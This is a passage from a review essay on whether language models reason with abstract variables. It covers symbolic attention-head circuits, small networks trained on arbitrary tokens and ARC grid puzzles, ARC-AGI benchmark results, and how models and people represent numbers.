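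Some philosophers doubt that success on such tests amounts to reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models produce text from learned associations, and that it looks like reasoning because the people who wrote the training text were reasoning. Associations between letters cannot explain success here, since nothing in ordinary text suggests z after k w b f. A defender of this view could appeal to associations between more abstract things, such as "last letter" and "next in the list", but a system that associates those, whatever the letters, already has something very like a rule.

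Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with invented languages in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described odd rules to several models in English, without examples, and chose rules whose correct results look unlike ordinary text. The models' output generally shifted in the direction the rules required, and sometimes matched the answer key exactly. This counts against explanations based on which words usually occur together, but it does not show how a model represents the rules. A large collection of shortcuts could in principle produce the same behaviour as variables.

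### An ABA pattern inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the variables themselves. Their main model was Llama-3.1 70B, and a typical problem looked like this, apart from the separators between tokens:

```
iac     ilege   iac
ptest   yi      ptest
ks      ixe     ?
```

In each problem, the model has to complete a row of tokens using the same pattern as the rows before it. A row that begins "ks ixe" ends in "ks" if the pattern is ABA and in "ixe" if it is ABB. The tokens were chosen at random from the model's vocabulary, so training text about "ks" or "ixe" wouldn't help the model choose between them. It has to detect which tokens in each row are the same. Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on rules of this type in 1999, and psychologists have used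 such tasks to argue that people think with symbols. Llama got 95% of the problems right after two complete rows.

Yang and colleagues attribute this success to three kinds of attention head. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and this model has 5,120 in total. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every earlier position. Where the two match, the head copies a third set of numbers, the value, from the earlier position to the current one. A head can therefore match on one kind of information and copy another.

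Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, use this. At the third token of the first row, their query for "iac" matches the key at the first token, which is also "iac". But the value they copy mostly represents the first token's position in the row, not its identity. The third token now carries the information "same as the first", which serves as the variable A. In the second row, "ptest" receives the same variable, although it has nothing else in common with "iac".

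At the end of the unfinished row, symbolic induction heads in the middle layers attend to the third token of each complete row and copy its variable. The model has then predicted that an A comes next, but not yet which token A stands for in that row.

Retrieval heads in the later layers use the variable as a pointer. They attend to the token in the role of A in the unfinished row, which is "ks", and copy it to the output.

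### Testing the three stages

A tidy story about what heads do needs experiments that could refute it. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token has different roles. With one complete row instead of two, a pair looks like this:

```
prompt 1 (ABA)     prompt 2 (ABB)
iac ilege iac      ilege iac iac
ks  ixe   ?        ixe   ks  ?
```

The third token is "iac" in both prompts, and the correct answer is "ks" in both. Only the role differs, since "iac" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. The researchers then ran the model on prompt 1 but replaced the output of one head with its output from prompt 2. If the head carries the identity of the token, nothing should change. If it carries the variable, the model should now look for a B and lean towards "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. They scored each head by

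*s* = [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] with the replacement − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] without it,

where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. If the model at first preferred "ks" by 4 points and the replacement cut this to 1, the head would score 3. A high score therefore shows that a head pushes the answer in the predicted direction, even if it does not change the answer alone.

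The researchers identified the symbol abstraction heads by replacing outputs at the third token of the complete rows, and the symbolic induction heads by replacing outputs at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule and reversed the two tokens in the unfinished row. Heads in later layers then shifted the answer from one token to the other, as expected if they carry the token itself.

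Other evidence supports this explanation. Each kind of head mostly attended to the positions that the explanation predicts. Ablating any one kind, starting with the highest-scoring heads, quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Ablating low-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left.

The variables are abstract, but not perfectly so. A classifier trained to distinguish ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs on one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of each output represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are. But the outputs were also more similar when the tokens were the same, so they carry some information about the tokens too.

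Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, measured how much this matters in three smaller models. She copied the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with ten complete rows into prompts with only one, which made the models more accurate. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA problems was the same whether or not the two prompts shared any tokens. When they shared none, the benefit on these problems was about two-thirds as large in Gemma 2-2B and about half as large in Qwen 3-4B. The rule is therefore nearly independent of the tokens in Llama, but considerably less so in Qwen.

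Wessel also tested whether a model builds this machinery from the rows in the prompt or already has it. Given only two tokens and no complete rows, Gemma could not know the rule, and it almost never repeated the first token. When she copied in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a longer ABA prompt, it repeated the first token 56% of the time. With the same two tokens but outputs from an ABB prompt, it repeated the second 73% of the time. The machinery must therefore already be in the weights, and the examples in a prompt determine which rule the model applies.

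Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in every Llama, Gemma and Qwen model they tested, but only weak evidence for them in GPT-2, which was also bad at the task. Similar stages appeared when models solved letter-string analogies and verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. The heads that mattered for ABA patterns also tended to matter for letter strings. Verbal analogies often relied on different heads, which often differed between synonyms and antonyms too. So models seem to carry out the same strategy in several places rather than use one general mechanism for every abstract problem.

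This is more direct evidence about models' internal format than the overlap between neurons for sums in digits and in words. The variable A corresponds to no English word, and "iac" and "ptest" have no meaning that could define it. At least for this one simple kind of rule, de Varda seems to be right that models compute in a form that is not natural language. The result also bears on his dispute with Vankov and colleagues, who said that researchers could not rule out symbols inside reasoning models. It shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to do something much like symbol manipulation without being designed for it.

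But the result does not show where the variables came from. Llama was trained on prose, code and tables, and could have learned to use pointers from any of them. Prose is full of pronouns, which act as pointers because a reader has to work out whom "she" refers to, whatever the woman's name is. Code also uses variables constantly.

### Networks that never saw a word

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on only ABA and ABB patterns to find out what teaches a network to form such variables. Each training example was one complete row followed by the first two tokens of another, such as "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22", and the network had to predict the next token, here "tok22". The tokens were arbitrary labels. The network had the same 12-layer design as the smallest GPT-2, but its training data contained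 no English, code or arithmetic.

The transformer developed symbol abstraction heads in its first layer, and they passed much the same tests as those in Llama. It did not develop the other two kinds of head. Instead, it stored the two tokens of the unfinished row in separate parts of its activations, one for each role. Later layers rearranged these parts according to the rule, so that the correct token ended up where the network reads out its answer.

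Li and Webb wanted a single number for how far a network relies on abstract variables, and they called it the flip rate. They first averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call these averages *e*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>B</sub>. Since the tokens are the same in both sets, the difference between the averages should reflect only the rule. They then gave the network a new ABA prompt with fresh tokens and changed its activation *z* at the third token, in every layer, to

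*z* − *e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub>

For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. Because the change comes from prompts with other tokens, the flip rate can be high only if the network represents the rule similarly for all tokens. The change would have no systematic effect on a network that had stored a separate response for each token.

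Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Tokens with a fixed role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 tokens | 5% | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The number of examples is the least informative of these. With only 200 examples, the network memorised its training data and could not solve new problems, so its lack of an abstract rule is unsurprising.

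The experiment with fixed roles is much more informative. In the extreme version, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could succeed by learning which group each token belonged to, without comparing tokens within a row. All the networks were close to perfect on new problems of the kind they had trained on, whatever the share of tokens with fixed roles. But the flip rate fell from 98% to almost nothing as that share increased.

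Li and Webb exposed the difference by swapping the two groups, so that every A token appeared as B and vice versa. Networks trained on fixed roles failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but succeeded with larger vocabularies, even when every token had had a fixed role in training. This makes sense if networks tend towards whichever solution is easier to learn. The roles of 100 tokens are easy to learn, but with thousands of tokens the rule is easier.

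The comparison between two rules and ten also changed the length of the patterns. The two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten were five-token patterns such as ABCBB and AABAA. Either having more patterns or having longer ones might have raised the flip rate.

Li and Webb conclude that varied data is the main cause of abstract variables, but that training time and network size also matter. They measured the flip rates in the table when each network first reached 95% accuracy. When they trained networks with small vocabularies long past that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, so less varied data had only delayed the abstract solution. Network size mattered even with a vocabulary of only 50 tokens. A transformer with 86 million weights had a flip rate of zero when it first became accurate, while one with half a million weights had a flip rate of 96%, presumably because it lacked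 the capacity for the shortcut. Both a large variety of tokens and a small network make it harder to solve the task without learning the rule.

The network's design had little effect on the flip rate. It was still 100% when Li and Webb forced a transformer's queries, keys and values to be the same, although Yang and colleagues had suggested that keeping them separate might help a transformer learn pointers. Li and Webb also tried a multilayer perceptron, a much simpler network that has no attention and passes the whole input through a few layers of neurons. Its flip rate also reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to become accurate. When more tokens had fixed roles, its flip rate fell, as the transformer's had.

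The perceptron's score is a little harder to interpret. It has no separate activations for each token, so Li and Webb had to change its activations as a whole, and they do not know how it carries out the rule. But the change worked with new tokens, which implies that the network represented the rule separately from the tokens.

A second task gave similar results. The network read two pairs and a question, with arbitrary tokens in place of words. Given the equivalent of "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", it had to answer "tall". To do this for any pair, it has to attach a label, such as "first pair" or "second pair", to both members. When Li and Webb exchanged the labels, the network gave the other pair's answer in every case if tokens could appear in any role, and in 44% of cases if some tokens were always names and others always attributes. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the rate was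 23%. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) likewise reports that a two-layer model, trained on sequences that follow abstract templates, learned to recognise and continue a template.

### What this leaves for language to do

These networks formed variables without any natural language, so language is not necessary for this kind of abstraction. That counts against the strongest version of the view that language itself makes reasoning possible. It also suggests that training on text may work so well because such varied data teaches a model to use variables, not because text consists of words and sentences.

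Text has much of what Li and Webb found to be effective. Its vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the 500 that were enough in their experiment. The same name can be the subject or the object of "loves", and almost any noun fits in "the ___ that I saw yesterday". Text also follows a vast number of patterns, from rhyme schemes to recipes. A network that learned what each word does in each pattern separately would have to store far more than one that learned the patterns with gaps for words.

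In other respects, text resembles the data that discouraged abstraction. "Eat" is nearly always a verb, and cats chase mice much more often than mice chase cats. A model can often predict the next word from such patterns alone, which might be why the variables in Gemma and Qwen still contain some information about particular tokens. Yang and colleagues mention a related weakness in both people and language models, whose reasoning depends on a problem's content as well as its form. Nobody has yet traced that weakness to the mixture of fixed and flexible roles in text, but Li and Webb's method would be a way to start investigating the link.

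Lupyan and colleagues could reply that they mean something else by abstraction. A variable is abstract because anything can fill it, whereas a word like "stolen" is abstract because it classifies events. Training on arbitrary tokens can teach a network that the third token repeats the first, but not what a theft is. So the experiment weakens the claim that language supplies the mechanisms for handling rules, but not the claim that it supplies many of the concepts the rules are about.

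Completing these sequences is also very different from open-ended reasoning. Li and Webb's main network only had to choose between two rules, and each row contained all the information it needed. Wessel describes the task as little more than a table with three columns and an instruction to copy one of them. Working out why a witness changed her story, by contrast, requires deciding which facts matter. Variables would help, since "*X* lied to protect *Y*" applies to any two people, but knowing how to fill a gap in a pattern is a small part of that reasoning.

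Even on the toy task, the networks developed only the first of Llama's three kinds of head. Li and Webb suspect that symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads appear only when a network has to handle many rules and it is often unclear which one applies, but they have not tested this. If they are right, more varied artificial data should produce the whole mechanism. Even then, the network might be able to use the mechanism only to complete patterns.

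## How far systems trained without natural language can reason

Completing an ABA pattern takes little reasoning, so the networks that Li and Webb trained on arbitrary tokens do not show how far a system could get without language. The coloured grids of ARC are a harder test. Engineers have tried to solve them using either language models or small networks trained only on grids, so ARC allows a rough version of the comparison that Lupyan and colleagues consider the most direct test of their view.

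### What the puzzles require

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC, a set of grid puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, and *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes three of them. One shifts every object a cell to the right but leaves its bottom and right edges in place. Another shrinks a big object and gives it the colour of some scattered dots. A third extends a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall. The solver usually sees two to four solved examples and may submit two answers. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

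ARC's rules draw on objects, goals, counting and geometry, so it touches on several of the domains that Rothschild includes in general reasoning, although they all appear as coloured squares. ARC-AGI-1 is the original version, ARC-AGI-2 (2025) has more complex rules in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with games.

### Three ways to solve a grid without language

Liao and Gu's network, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights and learns only from the puzzle it has to solve. It treats the puzzle as something to compress. In principle, this means finding the shortest program that prints all the puzzle's grids, where the program may print anything in place of the missing answer. For the mirror puzzle, a program that stores only the left-hand grids and reflects them is shorter than one that stores both sides. The shorter program will probably print the right answer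 too, because an exception for the last grid would make it longer.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so CompressARC trains a network to turn random numbers into a complete set of grids. It minimises

*L* = KL(*N*(μ, Σ) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)) + cross-entropy(output, known grids)

The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the input the network requires, and the second is the number needed to correct its mistakes on the known grids. The formula does not include the missing answer. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes, Liao and Gu take the network's output for the missing grid as its answer. This answer was correct for 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

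The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) presented in *Less is More*, has seven million weights in two layers. It won the first paper award in the 2025 contest, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The network holds the input grid *x*, a provisional answer *y* and a set of working activations *z*. It repeatedly applies the same function *f*:

*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), six times

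*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*), once

The two-layer network runs this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds, for as many as 672 successive layers of processing. A language model gets extra serial steps by writing text, while this network gets them from activations that cannot contain words, because it has never seen any.

The third approach treats each puzzle as a picture. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained VARC, a vision transformer with 18 million weights. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and relates them to one another by attention. VARC learns from 400 ARC puzzles, then trains for about 70 seconds on the worked pairs of each new puzzle. Combining it with a second kind of vision network raised its score on ARC-AGI-1 to 60.4%, practically the same as the human average of 60.2%.

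| System | Weights | Training data | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle itself | 20 | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC and similar puzzles | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| VARC | 18 million | ARC puzzles, with extra examples | 54.5 | 8.3 |
| VARC, combined networks | 73 million | As above | 60.4 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Text, then reinforcement learning | 15.8 | 1.3 |
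| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | Mainly language | 44.0 | 1.9 |
| Grok-4, with thinking | 1.7 trillion | Mainly language | 66.7 | 16.0 |

The small networks' scores come from the public evaluation puzzles, while the language models' scores come from the official leaderboard, so differences of a few points mean little. But the Tiny Recursive Model scored nearly three times as high as DeepSeek-R1 on ARC-AGI-1 with about a hundred-thousandth of the weights. Language training was evidently neither necessary for a respectable score nor enough to guarantee one. The best language-trained systems were ahead of the small networks, and one had reached 87.5% by the end of 2024.

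A respectable score on ARC-AGI-1 may not prove much about reasoning. Liao and Gu's comparison includes a program that learns nothing and searches by brute force through possible rules. It solved 40% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so many of the puzzles require less intelligence than they seem to.

### What the small networks bring to a puzzle

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a public copy of Jolicoeur-Martineau's network. The network receives each puzzle's grid along with a code that identifies the puzzle. When the researchers replaced this code with a blank or random one, accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

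This is less serious than it sounds, because the network receives only one grid and the code when it answers, not the worked pairs. During training, it learned a set of numbers for each code from that puzzle's worked pairs. Only those numbers can store which rule applies, so without them the network cannot determine which rule to apply. Roye-Azar and colleagues similarly suggest that the code acts as a key to a stored program and the rest of the network as its interpreter.

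A language model can infer the rule from the pairs in its prompt without any change to its weights, whereas the Tiny Recursive Model has to train on every new puzzle. In this respect the language model is more like people, who don't need hours of practice to understand what three pairs of grids have in common.

Part of the accuracy also comes from voting. The standard procedure gives the network 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours exchanged or the grids turned and shifted, and chooses the most common answer. With one unaltered copy, accuracy was 29.25% instead of 40%. The repeated steps contributed much less. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% after all four.

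Repetition matters more in Sudoku, where each digit restricts the others. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) built a version of the Tiny Recursive Model with a single set of working activations. It solved 85.1% of very hard Sudokus with 8 rounds, 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64. So a network trained without language can benefit from a long series of steps on some problems, even if the Tiny Recursive Model hardly does on ARC.

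The designers of these networks supplied a good deal of knowledge. They decided that swapping colours or rotating a grid should not change a puzzle's rule. Liao and Gu built this assumption into CompressARC, along with operations such as moving a pattern by one cell, and they looked at ARC's training puzzles while choosing the design. An ordinary vision network without this built-in knowledge, trained on one puzzle's worked pairs at a time, solved 0.75% of the puzzles, compared with 20% for CompressARC. Whatever language contributed to the designers' thinking may therefore have entered these systems indirectly, through the architecture.

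### Rows of digits and pictures

When a grid 30 cells wide is typed out as digits, a cell and the one directly below it are at least 30 tokens apart, although they touch in the picture. A model might fail a puzzle because it does not track the layout correctly, even if it can infer the rule.

Hu and colleagues measured how much information about layout helps a network trained only on grids. In their simplest version, the position of each cell was a single number, counted along the rows, and accuracy was 26.8%. Giving the network separate horizontal and vertical positions raised accuracy to 43.0%. Cutting the grid into patches that can contain several colours, and placing it at random positions and sizes on a larger canvas, raised accuracy to 54.5%. But putting the single-number positions back into the finished system lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. Apparently the network can learn most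 of the layout if it sees the same patterns in enough places and sizes.

Li and Xu (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, report that a standard vision transformer failed on most ARC tasks even after training on a million examples of each. After they changed how the model represented positions and objects, it scored close to 100% on more than half of the 400 public tasks. But they trained a separate network for each rule, so none had to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few pairs. Their result shows that the way a grid is represented strongly affects whether a network can learn a rule, which is a reason to be cautious in interpreting a language model's failure on grids written as digits.

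### How far practice on artificial puzzles transfers

ARC puzzles are artificial, and engineers can generate more of them with a program. VARC trained on the 400 training puzzles, with about a thousand generated examples of each. This training doubled its success on the evaluation puzzles, which have different rules. It solved 54.5% of them, compared with 26.4% when it could learn only from each puzzle's own example pairs.

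However, Mithil Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so the new rules were not entirely new. A network that has learned about reflection from one puzzle and about enclosed areas from another may need only to combine them. This is still a form of abstraction, but it is easier than inventing the concepts.

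Vakde's own system is the closest of these networks to a language model. It is a small transformer that reads grids as tokens and learns to predict the next token, and its training data contains no words. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Its ARC-AGI-1 score equals GPT-5's in Hu and colleagues' comparison, although it trained only on a small collection of grids, including the test puzzles' worked pairs, while GPT-5 trained on an enormous corpus. Training on grids would not help it answer questions posed in words, however.

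Larger networks did not perform better when training data were limited. A version of VARC with 66 million weights fitted its training puzzles better than one with 18 million but solved slightly fewer new ones. Jolicoeur-Martineau likewise found that a network with four layers scored 79.5% on Sudoku, while one with two layers scored 87.4%. Li and Webb had found a similar advantage for small networks.

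### Intended rules and shortcuts

A network can fit nearly all its training examples without learning the rule behind them. Glass and colleagues trained one version of their Sudoku network without averaging its activations over time. By the end of training, it solved 99.3% of the Sudokus in its training set but only 55.0% of new ones.

A maze can have several equally short paths, but the maze test accepts only the one that a particular search program found. Jolicoeur-Martineau's software enlarged the training set by rotating and reflecting the mazes together with their answers, and the transformed answers no longer followed that program's way of choosing between equally short paths. Glass and colleagues report that this reduced the Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%, and that accuracy reached 94.5% after they recalculated the answers. To score well, the network had to learn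 how the search program chose between equally short paths, as well as how to find a short path.

The same uncertainty affects ARC, which normally tests only one or two new grids per puzzle. If the object that should turn blue is also the largest in every example, a language model or a small network can apply the wrong rule and still produce the right grid. Researchers could detect many such shortcuts by generating a hundred more grids for a puzzle the system has solved, all of them grids where the right and wrong rules give different answers.

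### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

On ARC-AGI-2, the systems of 2026 score far higher than those in the table. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. Three other teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a language model with 176 billion weights. Several copies of the model independently write programs that transform the input grids and test them on the worked pairs. Another stage then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. The model was trained on language, but it writes the rules it finds as code.

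Networks trained from scratch have improved too, though not as much. Glass and colleagues report that the Universal Reasoning Model, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, had reached 16.0% with one attempt per puzzle. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. He does not say what data it was trained on, so it may have learned from more than grids. Even if it learned only from grids, it scored more than 50 points below Frieder's system.

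ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out what to do in an unfamiliar game. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the system receives a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no rules and no stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number people take on their first attempt. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

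The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the standard software for running the tests, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. By December, according to Faisal, the results were:

| Model | Standard software (%) | Software adapted by the model's provider (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
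| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The adapted software lets GPT-6.2 Astra carry its reasoning from one move to the next. A model that loses the reasoning behind its last move has to work out the game again, however well it reasons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, whose score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

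Zeng and colleagues improved scores more by having models write a program that describes each game's mechanism. The model predicts what an action will do, checks the program against what has happened, revises it and then uses it to plan. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6's score from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. As with the swapped cups, the model benefits from a reliable record of intermediate results. The record is mostly code, so the gain does not show that English is a good medium for this kind of reasoning.

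### What reinforcement learning adds

These models have also learned from rewards, so training on text does not account for all of their reasoning ability. In Wang's ARC data, DeepSeek-R1 solved more than three times as many puzzles as DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the reasoning training, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Frieder recorded the complete token sequences his agents produced so that the model could learn from its own attempts. For each of the two contests, one of his selected submissions used weights trained this way. However, he attributes the results to many design and training choices rather than to any single one.

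Systems trained only on rewards, such as the game-playing networks that Rothschild discusses, were much narrower. Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. They started from a model that had already learned from text, which suggests that training on text helped them learn new games more quickly. But the older networks were also far smaller and could not write and test programs.

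### Video models and language

Video covers far more subjects than coloured grids, but it is hard to find a video system trained without language. Rothschild points out that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, relies on a language model, and any generator that follows written instructions must have learned how words correspond to images, usually from captions.

Rothschild also says it is not entirely clear what training would teach a system to continue videos plausibly. He cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2024 that generative prediction works only for text and other discrete data. ARC grids are discrete and also compact. A 30 × 30 grid in ten colours holds at most about 3,000 bits, roughly a tenth as many as a single frame of Rothschild's video of the bicycle theft.

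The small networks therefore support one part of Rothschild's explanation and weaken another. They do well on compact data, as he would expect, but these data are not language. If compactness is what makes inference tractable, language is only one way to achieve it. Grids and chess notation, however, lack the breadth of language.

### Whether Rothschild's claim survives

Chollet designed ARC to test general intelligence, and VARC matched the average person on the test's first version. Taken literally, this result comes close to meeting Rothschild's condition for giving up his claim.

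Even so, this is hardly a refutation. The networks solved new puzzles, so they did not just memorise answers, but the brute-force search showed that many of these puzzles do not require general reasoning. The networks are also narrow, since each was trained for one kind of problem, and the version of the Tiny Recursive Model that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. Rothschild's standard is reasonable inference in many domains, and a network that can only fill in grids does not meet it.

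Lupyan and colleagues predicted more specifically that networks without language would struggle with relational and analogical reasoning. The results on ARC-AGI-1 count somewhat against this prediction, because its puzzles consist largely of relations between shapes. The low scores on ARC-AGI-2 fit the prediction better.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing Rothschild's other condition, learning new games at a human pace. GPT-6.2 Astra can now learn at that pace, at least on these games and with the adapted software, but it was trained on language. The contrast Rothschild relies on has therefore become stronger since he described it.

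The comparison is still unfair, because Frieder's language model has nearly 10,000 times as many weights as VARC and its training covered far more subjects. Enlarging VARC would not fix this, since the larger version already had too little data to benefit from its size. A better test would train a large network on millions of different games, simulated worlds and programs, with no prose or captions, and then give it kinds of problems that were not in its training. If it learned to solve them quickly, the advantage of text would seem to lie in its variety. If its skills remained separate, Rothschild would have much better evidence that language connects them.

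## Whether text alone teaches number, space and colour

Small networks can learn rules from grids without any text. The view that text leaves out the foundations of human knowledge is about the opposite case, a network trained only on text. The case that such models represent things as people do is strongest for two core systems, number and places. Colour is not a core system, but it is a good test of how much writing conveys about something the learner has never sensed. For each of the three, a model might state the facts, predict correctly in new cases, or show the same signature limits as people, and most of the disagreement is about the limits.

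### How people compare numbers

People asked for the larger of two digits answer faster for 1 and 9 than for 1 and 2, which psychologists call the distance effect. They also answer faster for 1 and 2 than for 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by one. This is the size effect. Moyer and Landauer proposed in 1967 that a single formula covers both, with the time proportional to

log(larger / (larger − smaller))

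The difference between the natural logarithms of two numbers is 0.12 for 8 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 2.20 for 1 and 9. This difference depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, as does infants' success at telling groups of dots apart, so many psychologists concluded that digits activate the same approximate number system.

Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, dispute this. People encounter small numbers more often than large ones and recognise familiar symbols faster, which could produce a size effect without any sense of quantity. When people learned new number symbols, the size effect depended mainly on how often each symbol appeared, and much less on the ratios between the values. *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* reports that changing the frequency of ordinary digits also alters the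 effect.

If the distance and size effects come from one ratio code, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. In *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026) found this link when people compared groups of dots, but not when they compared two-digit numbers or decimals. The link did appear for numerals among participants who reliably showed both effects, so the question remains open. But if people's responses to numerals may not reveal their early number system, a ratio effect in a model that reads numerals is weak evidence that the model has one.

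### Numerals as strings and as quantities

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models treat numerals as quantities or as strings of characters, using problems like this one. A chemist needs a solution with a concentration of 785 parts per million and has only 685 and 791. The better choice is 791 because it is closer in value, but 685 looks more like 785 because only one digit differs.

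They measured similarity of spelling by edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. For quantity they used

1 − exp(−|ln *x* − ln *y*|)

For positive numbers this is just one minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The two measures can disagree sharply:

| Pair | Edit distance | Ratio distance |
|---|---|---|
| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.127 |
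| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 100 and 200 | 1 | 0.500 |

Measured by ratio, 685 is about 17 times as far from 785 as 791 is. A plain difference would also put 791 closer, but it would make 100 and 200 as far apart as 685 and 785. A ratio code puts 100 and 200 four times as far apart as 685 and 785.

Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong test tube in 37% of these problems, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o was wrong in 0.02% and 0.41%, respectively. The tendency to go by spelling is therefore not inevitable in language models.

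Marjieh and colleagues also asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, ratio distance alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone for 21%, and both together for 73%. The separate figures add up to more than 73% because numbers close in value often share digits. Plain numerical difference accounted for less of the variation than ratio distance. When the prompt labelled the numerals as integers, edit distance alone still accounted for 16%.

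The models' judgements therefore contain a good deal of ratio structure, but spelling can also mislead the models, which cannot happen to an infant looking at dots. The ratings do not show where the ratio structure comes from. A model that had read about the psychology of number could produce some of it by imitation, but the activations are harder to explain that way.

### Number lines and dials

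In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into simple sentences and measured the distances between the activations they produced. At every layer in the upper halves of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the distances fitted a logarithmic number line better than an evenly spaced one. On a logarithmic line, 10 is as far from 100 as 100 is from 1,000.

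Text could produce this spacing without any inborn sense of number. A system with limited capacity performs best when it makes its finest distinctions among the most common values. In a sample of six million whole numbers from web text, Cacioli found that the frequency of *n* fell roughly as *n*<sup>−0.77</sup>, close to the distribution for which a logarithmic code is ideal. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is only correlational, since nobody changed the frequencies to see whether the spacing also changed.

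The models' answers did not always reflect their internal number line. When Llama was asked which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", it was right 75% of the time when they differed by 5% and 89% when one was three times the other. From these answers, Cacioli estimated that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart reliably. That is within the human range of 10 to 25%, though the uncertainty runs from 4 to 36%. Mistral had much the same internal number line, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the quantities than on their ratio. On pairs of ordinary numerals, Mistral was right only half the time, because it favoured one answer position whatever the numbers were.

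The number line seemed to have the least effect on Llama's choices where it was clearest. Cacioli shifted the model's activations along the direction that tracks numerical size. In an early layer, where the line was still faint, this changed the model's choice about four times as much as a shift in a random direction, although the average change was under three percentage points. In a late layer with a very clear line, the ratio was only 1.2. A clear number line in the activations therefore does not show that the model uses it to compare numbers, although the later layers might use the information in some way that a shift in one direction does not disturb.

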